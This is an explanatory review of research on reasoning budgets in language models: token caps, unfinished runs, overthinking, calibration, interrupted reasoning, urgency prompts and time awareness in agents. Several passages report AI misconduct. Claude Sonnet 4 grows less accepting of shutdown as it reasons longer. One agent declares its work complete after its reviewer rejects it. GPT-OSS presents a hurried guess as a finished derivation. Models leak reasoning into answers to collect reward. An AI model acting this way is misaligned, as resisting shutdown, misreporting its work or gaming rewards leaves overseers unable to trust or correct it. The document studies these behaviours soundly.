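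Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a stricter method, budget forcing, in *s1* (2025). If the model is about to stop reasoning early, the software removes the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. When the model reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker itself and the model has to answer. Their model scored 57% on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition math problems, with about 7,300 reasoning tokens per problem. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning but falls once the model starts repeating itself.

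Budget forcing makes the model attempt an answer, but a plain cap on reasoning tokens can leave the user without one. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. With a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions, because it used the whole budget for reasoning and returned empty replies. The share without a usable answer fell to 14.5% with 8,000 tokens and to zero with 16,000.

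Models can reach larger token caps too. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) has a category for runs that use all 32,000 output tokens before the model finishes reasoning. It doesn't search the unfinished reasoning for usable code, since the model hasn't begun its answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, advises developers to check how often runs end this way before trusting any accuracy score.

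### Correct, wrong or unfinished

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, describe budgets with a method from medical statistics called competing risks. In a medical study, a patient may die of the disease under study, die of something else, or still be alive when the study ends. Similarly, by the time a model has used B tokens, its run is in one of three states:

- F₁(B) is the probability that it has finished with a correct answer.
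- F₂(B) is the probability that it has finished with a wrong answer.
- S(B) is the probability that it is still unfinished.

These add up to 1. Accuracy over all runs is F₁(B), while accuracy over finished runs is F₁(B) / (F₁(B) + F₂(B)).

Suppose a model answers contract questions in 100 runs with a cap on reasoning length, and 50 runs produce correct answers, 10 produce wrong answers and 40 don't finish. Accuracy is 50% across all runs but 83% (50 of 60) across those that finished.

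Suppose that without the cap, the same runs would have produced 85 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. If unfinished runs count as errors, the cap raises the error rate from 15% to 50%. But the model gave only 10 wrong answers under the cap. The cap was harmful because the user lost 35 correct answers, but it didn't make the model more likely to misread a contract.

Whether the cap is worth having depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, giving 0 for no answer and subtracting a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the capped model scores 50 − 10 = 40 and the uncapped model 85 − 15 = 70. With a penalty of 20, which they suggest for high-stakes questions, the capped model scores −150 and the uncapped model −215. The capped model does better at this penalty,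 but both models would score higher by not answering at all.

Leaving out the unfinished runs can mislead in the other direction, because runs on easy questions tend to finish first. With the smallest budget, DeepSeek-Reasoner answered only one in nine questions in the statistics test, and Hobor and colleagues found that these tended to be easier. Its median error was 5.9% with that budget and about 25% with the larger ones, but this difference doesn't show that less reasoning made it more accurate. The 83% in the contract example also leaves out 40 unfinished runs. These could all have ended correctly or all wrongly, so if every run had finished, the model could have scored anywhere from 50% to 90%.

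### What Jiang and colleagues found

Jiang and colleagues had ten open models attempt each of 2,787 competition mathematics problems ten times, producing 278,700 responses. They capped each response at 4,096 tokens and switched off the models' separate thinking mode, so the models worked through each problem in the reply itself.

One problem asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The correct answer is 97, which Qwen3 8B found after 1,478 tokens in one run. In another it miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third it was still testing small primes when it reached the cap.

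The table gives results for four of the models on the 1,387 problems the researchers kept for evaluation. The percentages come from their published counts.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy over finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

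Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B had almost the same accuracy over all runs, but Qwen3 usually failed by giving a wrong answer, while more than four in five of Qwen3.5's failures were unfinished runs. A larger budget would therefore probably help Qwen3.5 much more than Qwen3. Gemma4 31B beat Qwen3.5 9B by nine points over all runs, but the two were equally accurate on the runs they finished.

The results also depend heavily on the budget when budgets are small. On average, models solved 10.5% of the problems at least once in ten attempts within 256 tokens, 51.4% within 512, 83.8% within 1,024 and 95.8% within the full 4,096. Jiang and colleagues calculated the figures for smaller budgets by checking which of the recorded runs had finished within each limit. This assumes that the model would have written the same text under a smaller cap. That is reasonable if the model isn't told about the cap, but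 it wouldn't hold for an effort setting or an announced budget, which can change the reasoning from the start.

The method also shows how the prospects of an unfinished run change over time. Let h₁(t) be the rate at which runs still going at token t finish correctly, and h₂(t) the rate at which they finish wrongly. Then

S(B) = exp(−∫₀ᴮ [h₁(t) + h₂(t)] dt)

and

F₁(B) = ∫₀ᴮ S(t) h₁(t) dt

with h₂ in place of h₁ for wrong answers. In all ten models, h₁ rose early and then fell. For some, including Gemma4 31B, h₂ eventually exceeded h₁, so runs that finished late were more likely to end wrongly than correctly. We therefore shouldn't expect unfinished runs to do as well as finished ones if they get more tokens, although extra tokens still add some correct answers.

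Jiang and colleagues then used these probabilities to choose a model and a cap for each new problem. Compared with always using Gemma4 31B, this cut costs by 53% at hypothetical prices, while accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. But they kept the full cap for most problems, so the savings came mainly from using cheaper models.

Unfinished runs also affect tests of larger models. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems at medium effort and scored unfinished runs as wrong. Depending on the format of the problem, 3% to 25% of the replies ran out of tokens, mostly on problems of intermediate size. As a result, in three of the four formats, accuracy didn't fall steadily as the problems got bigger. Leaving out the unfinished runs would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes.

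Models can hit the same token cap more often when the problems are harder. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), eight models could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem. Fewer than 1% of their runs hit the cap on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems. On the harder AIME problems, the four reasoning models hit it in 6.8% to 11.4% of runs.

A very tight cap on reasoning tokens can make a model do worse than it would with no reasoning at all. *Broken Chains* (2026) limited models to a fraction of the tokens they normally needed for AIME problems. Gemini solved 67% of the problems without reasoning but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short. The paper suggests that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model, though missing answers would also lower the score. The effect varied a lot by model. With a tenth of the usual tokens, Grok still solved 83%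 of the problems, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A large enough budget would prevent unfinished runs, but Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which several models did worse with more reasoning. They tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

They varied length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural version, they didn't mention a budget, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The main tasks were these:

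- **Counting with irrelevant mathematics.** The prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, in both versions. With five distracting statements, R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural version.
- **Counting with irrelevant code.** The distractions are snippets of Python. Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled version, while o3 improved.
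- **Predicting grades.** The model predicts a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best guide, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they got worse. Qwen3-32B got better.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model works out who has which job, house or pet from a list of clues. Longer answers were less accurate in the natural version, but results were mixed in the controlled one.

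The models' written reasoning suggests some explanations. In the counting tasks, models tried to use everything in the prompt, and often considered the simple answer before going back to the irrelevant details. In the longest answers to the puzzles, they tested too many possibilities and kept doubting their earlier deductions. A model with a large budget might likewise find clause 9 of the contract and then reject it because of an unrelated definition.

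Models also treated easy questions as famous hard ones. One prompt gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models started calculating because the prompt resembled the birthday paradox. Adding more distractions tended to help, especially for o3, probably because the resemblance became less obvious.

All the models predicted grades more accurately when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades as examples, and longer reasoning then did little harm to most of them. Longer reasoning also caused no problems on standard arithmetic tests. The harm therefore seems to depend on the prompt containing something misleading and little to check it against.

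The controlled version is better evidence that a larger budget causes mistakes. In the natural version, a model may write a long answer because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the length could be a result of the mistakes. R1's 40-point drop appeared only in the natural version, which suggests that giving R1 a larger budget would do far less harm. However, in the controlled version, "ultrathink" changes the wording of the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning.

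Longer reasoning also changed what Claude Sonnet 4 said about itself. On questions such as how it felt about being unplugged for a better assistant, it accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline, and the other safety questions mostly showed no clear trend.

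Later studies have repeated parts of this work. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural method on four benchmarks. Without distractions, longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on the other two. With misleading documents added, longer answers were worse on all four, for every model. This fits the original results, but again the length may have been a sign of difficulty rather than the cause of the worse answers.

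*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) avoids this problem by switching thinking on and off. The task was to ignore stray instructions in a reference text. Thinking made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, and only larger models benefited.

How far accuracy drops in long answers also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was 93.3% accurate in its best group and 44.4% accurate in the group with the longest answers. The newer Qwen3-30B-Thinking was 84.4% accurate in the group with its longest answers, a few points below its best. Some decline is expected because harder problems take longer.

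*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) controlled for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Reasoning length made little difference on questions that the model almost always or almost never got right. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter.

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that accuracy would be higher if each run stopped the first time it had the correct answer. Applying that rule requires already knowing the answer, so it only shows how much accuracy is lost by reasoning past the correct answer.

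*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested a practical rule of removing the end of the reasoning and asking for an answer. Removing the last quarter barely lowered accuracy. Removing more corrected more wrong answers, but keeping only the first quarter lowered accuracy overall. Some of the corrections may have been luck, since a model that gets a question wrong sometimes gets it right on a second attempt.

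### Confidence at different budgets

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Researchers usually measure this by grouping answers by stated confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. A calibration error of 0 is perfect.

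Several studies conclude that more reasoning makes models overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' stated confidence in wrong answers was often above 85%, and that this confidence rose significantly with more reasoning effort. Part of the rise may come from a change in which questions are answered wrongly, if more effort corrects some of the easier mistakes.

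*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the same trend for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became more overconfident as its thinking budget grew. But the task was to guess how confident scientists were in statements about climate and the causes of cancer. A model can overestimate the scientists' confidence and still be unsure of its guess, so this result doesn't show how confident Gemini was in its own answers.

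The weakest evidence comes from *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026), which tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions. Hiremath and Hiremath argue that too much reasoning causes overconfidence, but the model's reported calibration error fell from 0.104 with a light budget to 0.050 with a medium one and 0.015 with a heavy one. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These figures are inconsistent, because the calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

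*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although their accuracy was almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%). Two of the reasoning models have identical figures throughout the main results, probably because of a copying error, so six of the comparisons are doubtful.

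Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned longer, even though their accuracy on these questions changed little. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. When they removed the parts where the model considered alternatives or backtracked, the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Using budget forcing to make the models reason longer than usual didn't reliably improve calibration.

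Larger reasoning budgets can make a model's confidence more useful, even if it remains too high. Jurayj and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME24, using budget forcing with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, and measured the probability the model assigned to its answer. With more tokens, the model solved more problems and became more confident in its correct answers. This makes it easier to accept only answers above a confidence threshold and treat the rest as unanswered.

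Newer models are still overconfident at every effort level. Hobor and colleagues asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for ranges that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. With more effort the models gave wider ranges, but these didn't contain the true figure significantly more often. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 37.3% at high effort, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

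Stated confidence doesn't simply rise with the length of the reasoning, but it doesn't follow accuracy closely either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% and tracked accuracy better in reasoning models. On one set of easy questions, stated confidence was 80.5%, but the models were right 92% of the time.

Asking the same question several times may be more informative than asking the model how sure it is. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that reasoning usually made the probability a model assigned to its answer a worse guide to whether the answer was correct. This may be because the answer often already appears in the reasoning, so the model is almost certain to repeat it. But reasoning made agreement between repeated answers a better guide in all 16 combinations of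 model and test where comparison was possible.

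## What happens when reasoning is interrupted or told to hurry

The budgets described so far are ones that developers set before the model starts work, but a user can also lose patience while it is working. After watching the model reason for three minutes, the person with the contract question might cut it off, which takes away tokens it could have used, or ask it to hurry without reducing the tokens available.

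### Interrupting a model partway

Wu and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, simulated the impatient user in three steps:

1. The model solves a problem without interruption, and the researchers record its reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering.
2. They cut the trace at a fraction X of its length. With X = 0.3, they keep the first 30%.
3. They insert a message at the cut and let the model continue from there.

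They made the cut at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and defined accuracy after interruption as

A(X) = P(a′ = a* | X, i)

where a′ is the model's answer after the interruption, a* is the correct answer and i is the inserted message.

In a hard interrupt, the message ends the reasoning. One version only closes the reasoning section, so the model can write its answer in any form. A stricter version also starts the answer, by opening either the box that holds a final answer in maths or a block of code.

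A soft interrupt adds a message to the model's reasoning but leaves the reasoning section open. The researchers wrote the message in the model's voice, as if the model had noted that the user wanted a quick answer. It ends with a promise to "complete my reasoning promptly and deliver the solution without delay". They didn't use an ordinary user message because that would close the reasoning section, and some models can't open a new one.

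The three main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. All are open models, because companies that sell access to closed models don't let outsiders edit the reasoning partway through. The maths problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. Each model attempted every AIME problem 16 times and the other problems once.

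### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

After a hard interrupt, accuracy was mostly higher the more reasoning the model had already done. We would want this from an "anytime" system, which can stop at any moment and give its best answer so far. When the researchers only closed the reasoning section, even cutting it off halfway reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

But the models often kept reasoning in the answer itself, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at 30%, answers were up to 10 times as long as usual. On the maths problems, accuracy dropped sharply when they also wrote the start of the answer for the model, which left it less room to reason first.

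Starting the answer didn't prevent leakage in programming, because a model can reason in the comments of its code. One program had to find the roads whose closure would lengthen the shortest route between two towns. Its comments run for about two pages. In them, the model proposes a rule, tests it on the sample data, finds that it fails, writes "So I'm stuck again" and tries another rule.

When reasoning leaks into the answer, the user waits for reasoning they tried to stop. Leakage also makes small reasoning budgets look better than they are, because a chart of accuracy against reasoning tokens leaves out the reasoning in the answer. Asking for brief reasoning from the start doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried Chain of Draft, in which the model writes only short notes for each step. After a cut at 30%, Qwen3-8B's answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and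 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes reasoned after answering. One problem says that Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When forced to give Caroline's age at once, the model answered 12, then worked through the problem and gave 24.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found leakage in newer models too. They searched the answers for reopened reasoning sections and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". After early stops, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained these signs, compared with about 20% for Gemma 4 E4B and almost none for GPT-OSS-20B. But the search would miss reasoning that doesn't use such words, and GPT-OSS can write a full derivation in its answer without using "wait".

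Training may encourage leakage. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes earlier work in which models earned a higher reward for responses that counted as having no reasoning phase. The paper reports that a response could count this way because of how it began, even if the model then reasoned in the answer.

Forcing an immediate answer has the opposite problem, because it can hide the model's progress. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), 59% of the failures after a forced answer were outputs of one or two characters, typically a single number or symbol. The paper suggests that the demand for an answer makes the model reflexively output whatever is immediately available, even when its reasoning is heading toward the right result. So A(X) is probably too high when the model can leak and too low otherwise.

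How much a hard interrupt lowers accuracy also depends on the problem. Wu and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by the length of the uninterrupted reasoning trace. For most models, interrupting early made almost no difference on the problems with the shortest traces, but clearly lowered accuracy on those with mid-length traces. It had little effect on the problems with the longest traces, which the models usually got wrong even without an interruption.

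Nguyen and colleagues stopped models at random points in their reasoning and collected eight answers at each point. Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning, but on individual questions it fell back slightly more than chance would explain, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Stopping early, however, can leave a correct answer with weaker support. When an AI judge scored how well the reasoning justified the answer, correct answers from automatic stopping rules scored lower than correct answers from full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons.

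### Panic after a request to speed up

Soft interrupts usually worked well on the easier maths problems. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS shortened their reasoning and stayed about as accurate as before, while Magistral's reasoning hardly changed. When the request came at the 90% point, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens to discuss the request.

On AIME and LiveCodeBench, some runs stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this behavior panic. They count a run as panicked if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context (fewer than 1,000 tokens if 100,000 remain), whether or not the answer is right. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B panicked.

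| Point of the request | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Changing the threshold from 1% to 0.5% or 2% makes little difference. The rate for AIME at the 30% point stays between 30.0% and 30.5%, so nearly all of the runs counted stopped very quickly. The researchers also labeled 50 runs by hand and agreed with the 1% rule on 90% of them.

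Panic rates vary a lot between models. Qwen3-8B's rate was only 3.8% of AIME runs at the 30% point, but it rose to 13.1% when the model reasoned in short notes. GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 52.8%, compared with about 31% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and their project page gives up to 25% for programming alone. Panic can't explain a loss that large for GPT-OSS-20B on programming. The model panicked in at most 8.3% of those runs, so panic could have lowered its accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. The larger loss must come from another model, such as Qwen3, or from another cause.

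When the model was asked to speed up at the 30% point, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. Elsewhere the paper attributes up to 80% of the lost accuracy to panic, and it doesn't reconcile the two figures. Some new errors would occur by chance, because the model regenerates the rest of its reasoning after the cut. But chance errors would mostly appear in runs where the model kept reasoning, so they are probably a small part of the total.

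In one panicked run, a little more work might have been enough to solve the problem. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The problem asks for m + n, where m/n is the probability, in lowest terms, that she won the grand prize given that she won a prize.

Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one of those wins the grand prize, so the probability of the grand prize given a prize is 1/115 and the answer is 116. GPT-OSS had found 115 and was checking it when the request arrived. It wrote that it had everything it needed and ended its reasoning. In its answer it correctly derived 115 again, but then simplified (1/210)/(115/210) to 1/105 and gave 106.

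GPT-OSS had room for thousands more tokens and could have checked the last line. A hard interrupt at the same point might have led to the same mistake, but then the missing tokens could have explained it. Here the enforced limit didn't change, so the signal to hurry caused the mistake.

The model may be responding to more than time pressure, though. The inserted text has the model promise to deliver the solution, and a natural continuation is to deliver it. A control message of similar length that didn't mention time would show how much the interruption itself matters.

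Another of the paper's experiments comes close to such a control. The researchers corrected the problem partway through the reasoning, with or without mentioning the user's limited time. Mentioning it made no significant difference to accuracy, even though that version also promised a solution "without delay". Both versions ended by introducing the model's updated reasoning, which prompts the model to continue. Whether a model panics may therefore depend as much on how the message ends as on its urgency.

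(The corrections themselves lowered accuracy by up to 60% when they came late, partly because models doubted them. But a correction changes the evidence, so a different answer is what the user wants. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which interrupted web agents including Claude Opus 4.5, likewise changed the instructions and didn't ask for speed.)

We don't know how often leading closed models panic. Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4 Mini's hidden reasoning, had it write its reasoning in the visible reply, and found both leakage and panic. They warn that this isn't a test of how the model normally reasons.

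### Urgent wording at the start of a request

Most hurried users mention the hurry in their first message, which seems to do much less harm. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described at the start, adding a sentence about being in a hurry shortened replies on average by 10.6% on OpenBookQA (commonsense questions), 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA (graduate-level science). The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, and how much shorter the science replies became.

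| Model | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Length on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.2 | −0.1 | +3.9 | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | +0.1 | +0.9 | +4.2 | −0.8% |
| QwQ-32B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +2.9 | −7.5% |

Wang and colleagues write that five of the six models improved on GPQA, but by their accuracy figures all six did. Their table seems to swap two numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that urgency steers models towards more efficient reasoning and away from needless exploration. The DeepSeek model doesn't fit this explanation well, since it gained the most but barely shortened its replies. GPQA has only 198 questions, so gains of three or four points could partly be due to chance, even with five answers to each question. They also didn't test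 a control sentence that conveyed no urgency.

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, which may have discouraged guessing. The models were also told to hurry before they began, so they could plan a shorter solution, whereas a model told at the 30% point has to deal with unfinished work.

The undated blog post *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* describes an informal test of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus on programming tasks. Each prompt began either with "URGENT" and a mention of a customer demo the next morning, or with an assurance that there was no rush. Another model scored the programs out of 10 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

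On a program that reads tables, urgency lowered Sonnet's average score from 7.60 to 6.67 and Opus's from 8.25 to 7.31. On a program that limits how often users can send requests, urgency raised Sonnet's score from 7.75 to 8.22, perhaps because the hurried versions were simpler. Urgency made no difference on the third task. The models rated their confidence at 8 to 10 out of 10 in every condition, and the urgent jobs took about as long as the others.

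The relaxed prompt also told the model to "build it well", so it wasn't neutral. Four other prompts presented the work as unhurried, for example as an old, low-priority ticket. Opus averaged 7.69 with these prompts on the table-reading program. Compared with these prompts, the apparent effect of urgency falls from 0.94 points to 0.38 for Opus and from 0.93 to 0.69 for Sonnet. Opus had only four runs per prompt, so its remaining difference could easily be chance.

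Some tests of urgency also include an instruction to cut corners. *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of small models, uses an urgent message that combines news of a system being down with a request for "something that works on the visible inputs". A model that then writes a program handling only those inputs has followed the instruction, so we learn little about the effect of urgency.

Models can also respond too slowly when the user describes an emergency without asking for speed. *MortalMATH* (2026) combined maths problems with situations such as a failed parachute. Reasoning models still generated long traces, often taking 10 to 15 seconds to answer. So models may shorten their reasoning because of an explicit request for speed, and not because they infer that time is short.

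### Whether a hurried user has asked for a guess

One could argue that panic is just obedience. Wu and colleagues told models to "speed up reasoning and provide an answer as soon as possible", and the soonest possible answer is an immediate guess. On this view, GPT-OSS did what the user asked, and the lost accuracy is a consequence of answering quickly.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on what the user values. Suppose a correct answer is worth V and each extra token costs the user λ in waiting time. The current answer has probability p of being right, and t more tokens would raise this to q. Stopping now is the better choice if

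λt > (q − p)V

A model can misjudge this even when it is trying to comply, either by overestimating the user's impatience (λ too high) or by overrating its unfinished answer (p too high).

*VERS* (2026) let a model reason until it had given the same answer four times in a row, then compared different ways of finishing. Stopping there and writing an answer gave an accuracy of 49.4%. Continuing to reason normally reached 53.2% but took another 2,388 tokens. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its reasoning more concise, it reached 53.0% with 588 more tokens, about a quarter as many. Concise reasoning is therefore an option between answering immediately and reasoning in full. A user in a hurry might well wait for 588 tokens to gain 3.6 points, though the margin of error on that gain is about as large as the gain itself.

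The timing of panic is evidence that models misjudge when their answer is good enough. If they judged this well, they should stop most often near the end, but GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs at the 30% point and 4.6% at the 90% point. Many answers aren't settled by 30%. *Concise-9B* (2026), which trained a model to reason more briefly, found that before this training the model had settled on its final answer within the first 36% of its reasoning in only half of the traces. Those traces came from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

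The differences between models are more consistent with panic coming from obedience than from a lack of ability. Among the DeepSeek models, the 70-billion-parameter version followed the request to speed up more faithfully than the 8-billion one, and its accuracy on AIME dropped substantially when the request came early. GPT-OSS-120B also panicked more than GPT-OSS-20B. If panic came simply from a lack of ability, we would expect the larger models to panic less.

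A direct test would interrupt the reasoning at the same point each time and vary what the user says. One message could say that a rough guess is enough. Another could say that the user would like to finish soon but can wait another minute, and that a wrong answer would have serious consequences. A model that follows the user's instructions should stop at once after the first message and keep reasoning after the second. If it stops equally often after both, it isn't following them. The researchers would need several wordings of each message, given how much Dutta and colleagues' results changed with the wording, and a neutral message to measure the effect of interruption alone. A model could take any interruption as a cue to finish, much as Ozer and Nti's models seemed to treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

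Researchers could also test whether a model stops reasoning at sensible points by sampling several answers where its reasoning is cut off and checking whether they agree. A model that stops sensibly should stop more often at points where those answers agree.

Finally, they could look at what the model tells the user. Someone who knowingly gives a quick guess can say so, and the user can then decide whether to wait for a better answer. In the lottery example, GPT-OSS presented 106 as the result of a complete derivation and gave no sign that it had cut its checking short.

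## How deadlines on the clock change what a model delivers

The users in the last section asked models to hurry, but most set no deadline. With a deadline, the model also has to work out how much time is left, and the system receiving its answer may discard it if it arrives late, however good it is.

### What a model can know about the time

A model reads and writes tokens, and nothing in that process measures seconds. How long a reply takes depends on the hardware, the network and how busy the server is, none of which appears in the prompt. For example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card (Garikaparthi, 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*).

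A model can still get the time indirectly. Software can put a timestamp on each message or show a countdown, and an agent can check a clock with a tool. Without them, the model can only make a rough estimate from how much it has written. Wang and colleagues use the name Token-Time Hypothesis for the idea that models can convert tokens into time. They found that this ability varies with a model's size and reasoning ability.

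Models' estimates of how long they take to complete a task are often poor. Garikaparthi asked models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, and GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too high. Models often predicted times that would suit a person, which they could have learned from their training texts. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds.

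Newer agents estimate elapsed time much better when their transcripts contain clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, the factor rose to 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Much of the error came from short exam questions. On the longer tasks, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

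Agents don't always use a clock well when they have one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work for a set time, with a clock available. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. Some of Astra's punctual runs included idle time. In 14 of 158 reviewed runs, it seemed to finish early and then slept.

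In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent that could check the time at any moment declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again.

Agents also have trouble judging what elapsed time means for their task. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would look something up again when the earlier result, such as a stock price, might be out of date. Without timestamps, the agents' choices matched human preferences about as well as random guessing, which scores 50%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%.

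### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had two agents running the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to agree on seven items, including salary, location and vacation, and each had a private table of how many points each outcome was worth.

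The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute, and the prompt explained this rule. In the control condition, the prompt gave the time limit once. In the other condition, every incoming message also began with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left".

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) in the control condition and 97 of 300 (32%) with the countdown. Negotiations ran to around 630 words in both conditions, and the first offers were worth about the same. The main difference was in what the agents accepted. For offers of equal value and the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were over six times as high with the countdown.

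Here the model's answer should change even though the offer hasn't, because holding out for better terms makes sense only if there is time for another offer. The agents in the control condition mostly kept bargaining until they ran out of time.

When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so the agents weren't simply bad at negotiating. The timed negotiations in the control condition averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents usually had enough turns to agree. But a message limit is easier to follow, because the agents can count the messages and long messages don't use it up faster.

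Urgency cues that didn't state the time left worked even better than an exact countdown. If the model's only problem were not knowing the time, the countdown should have worked best, so the model apparently also had trouble turning a number of seconds into a decision to settle.

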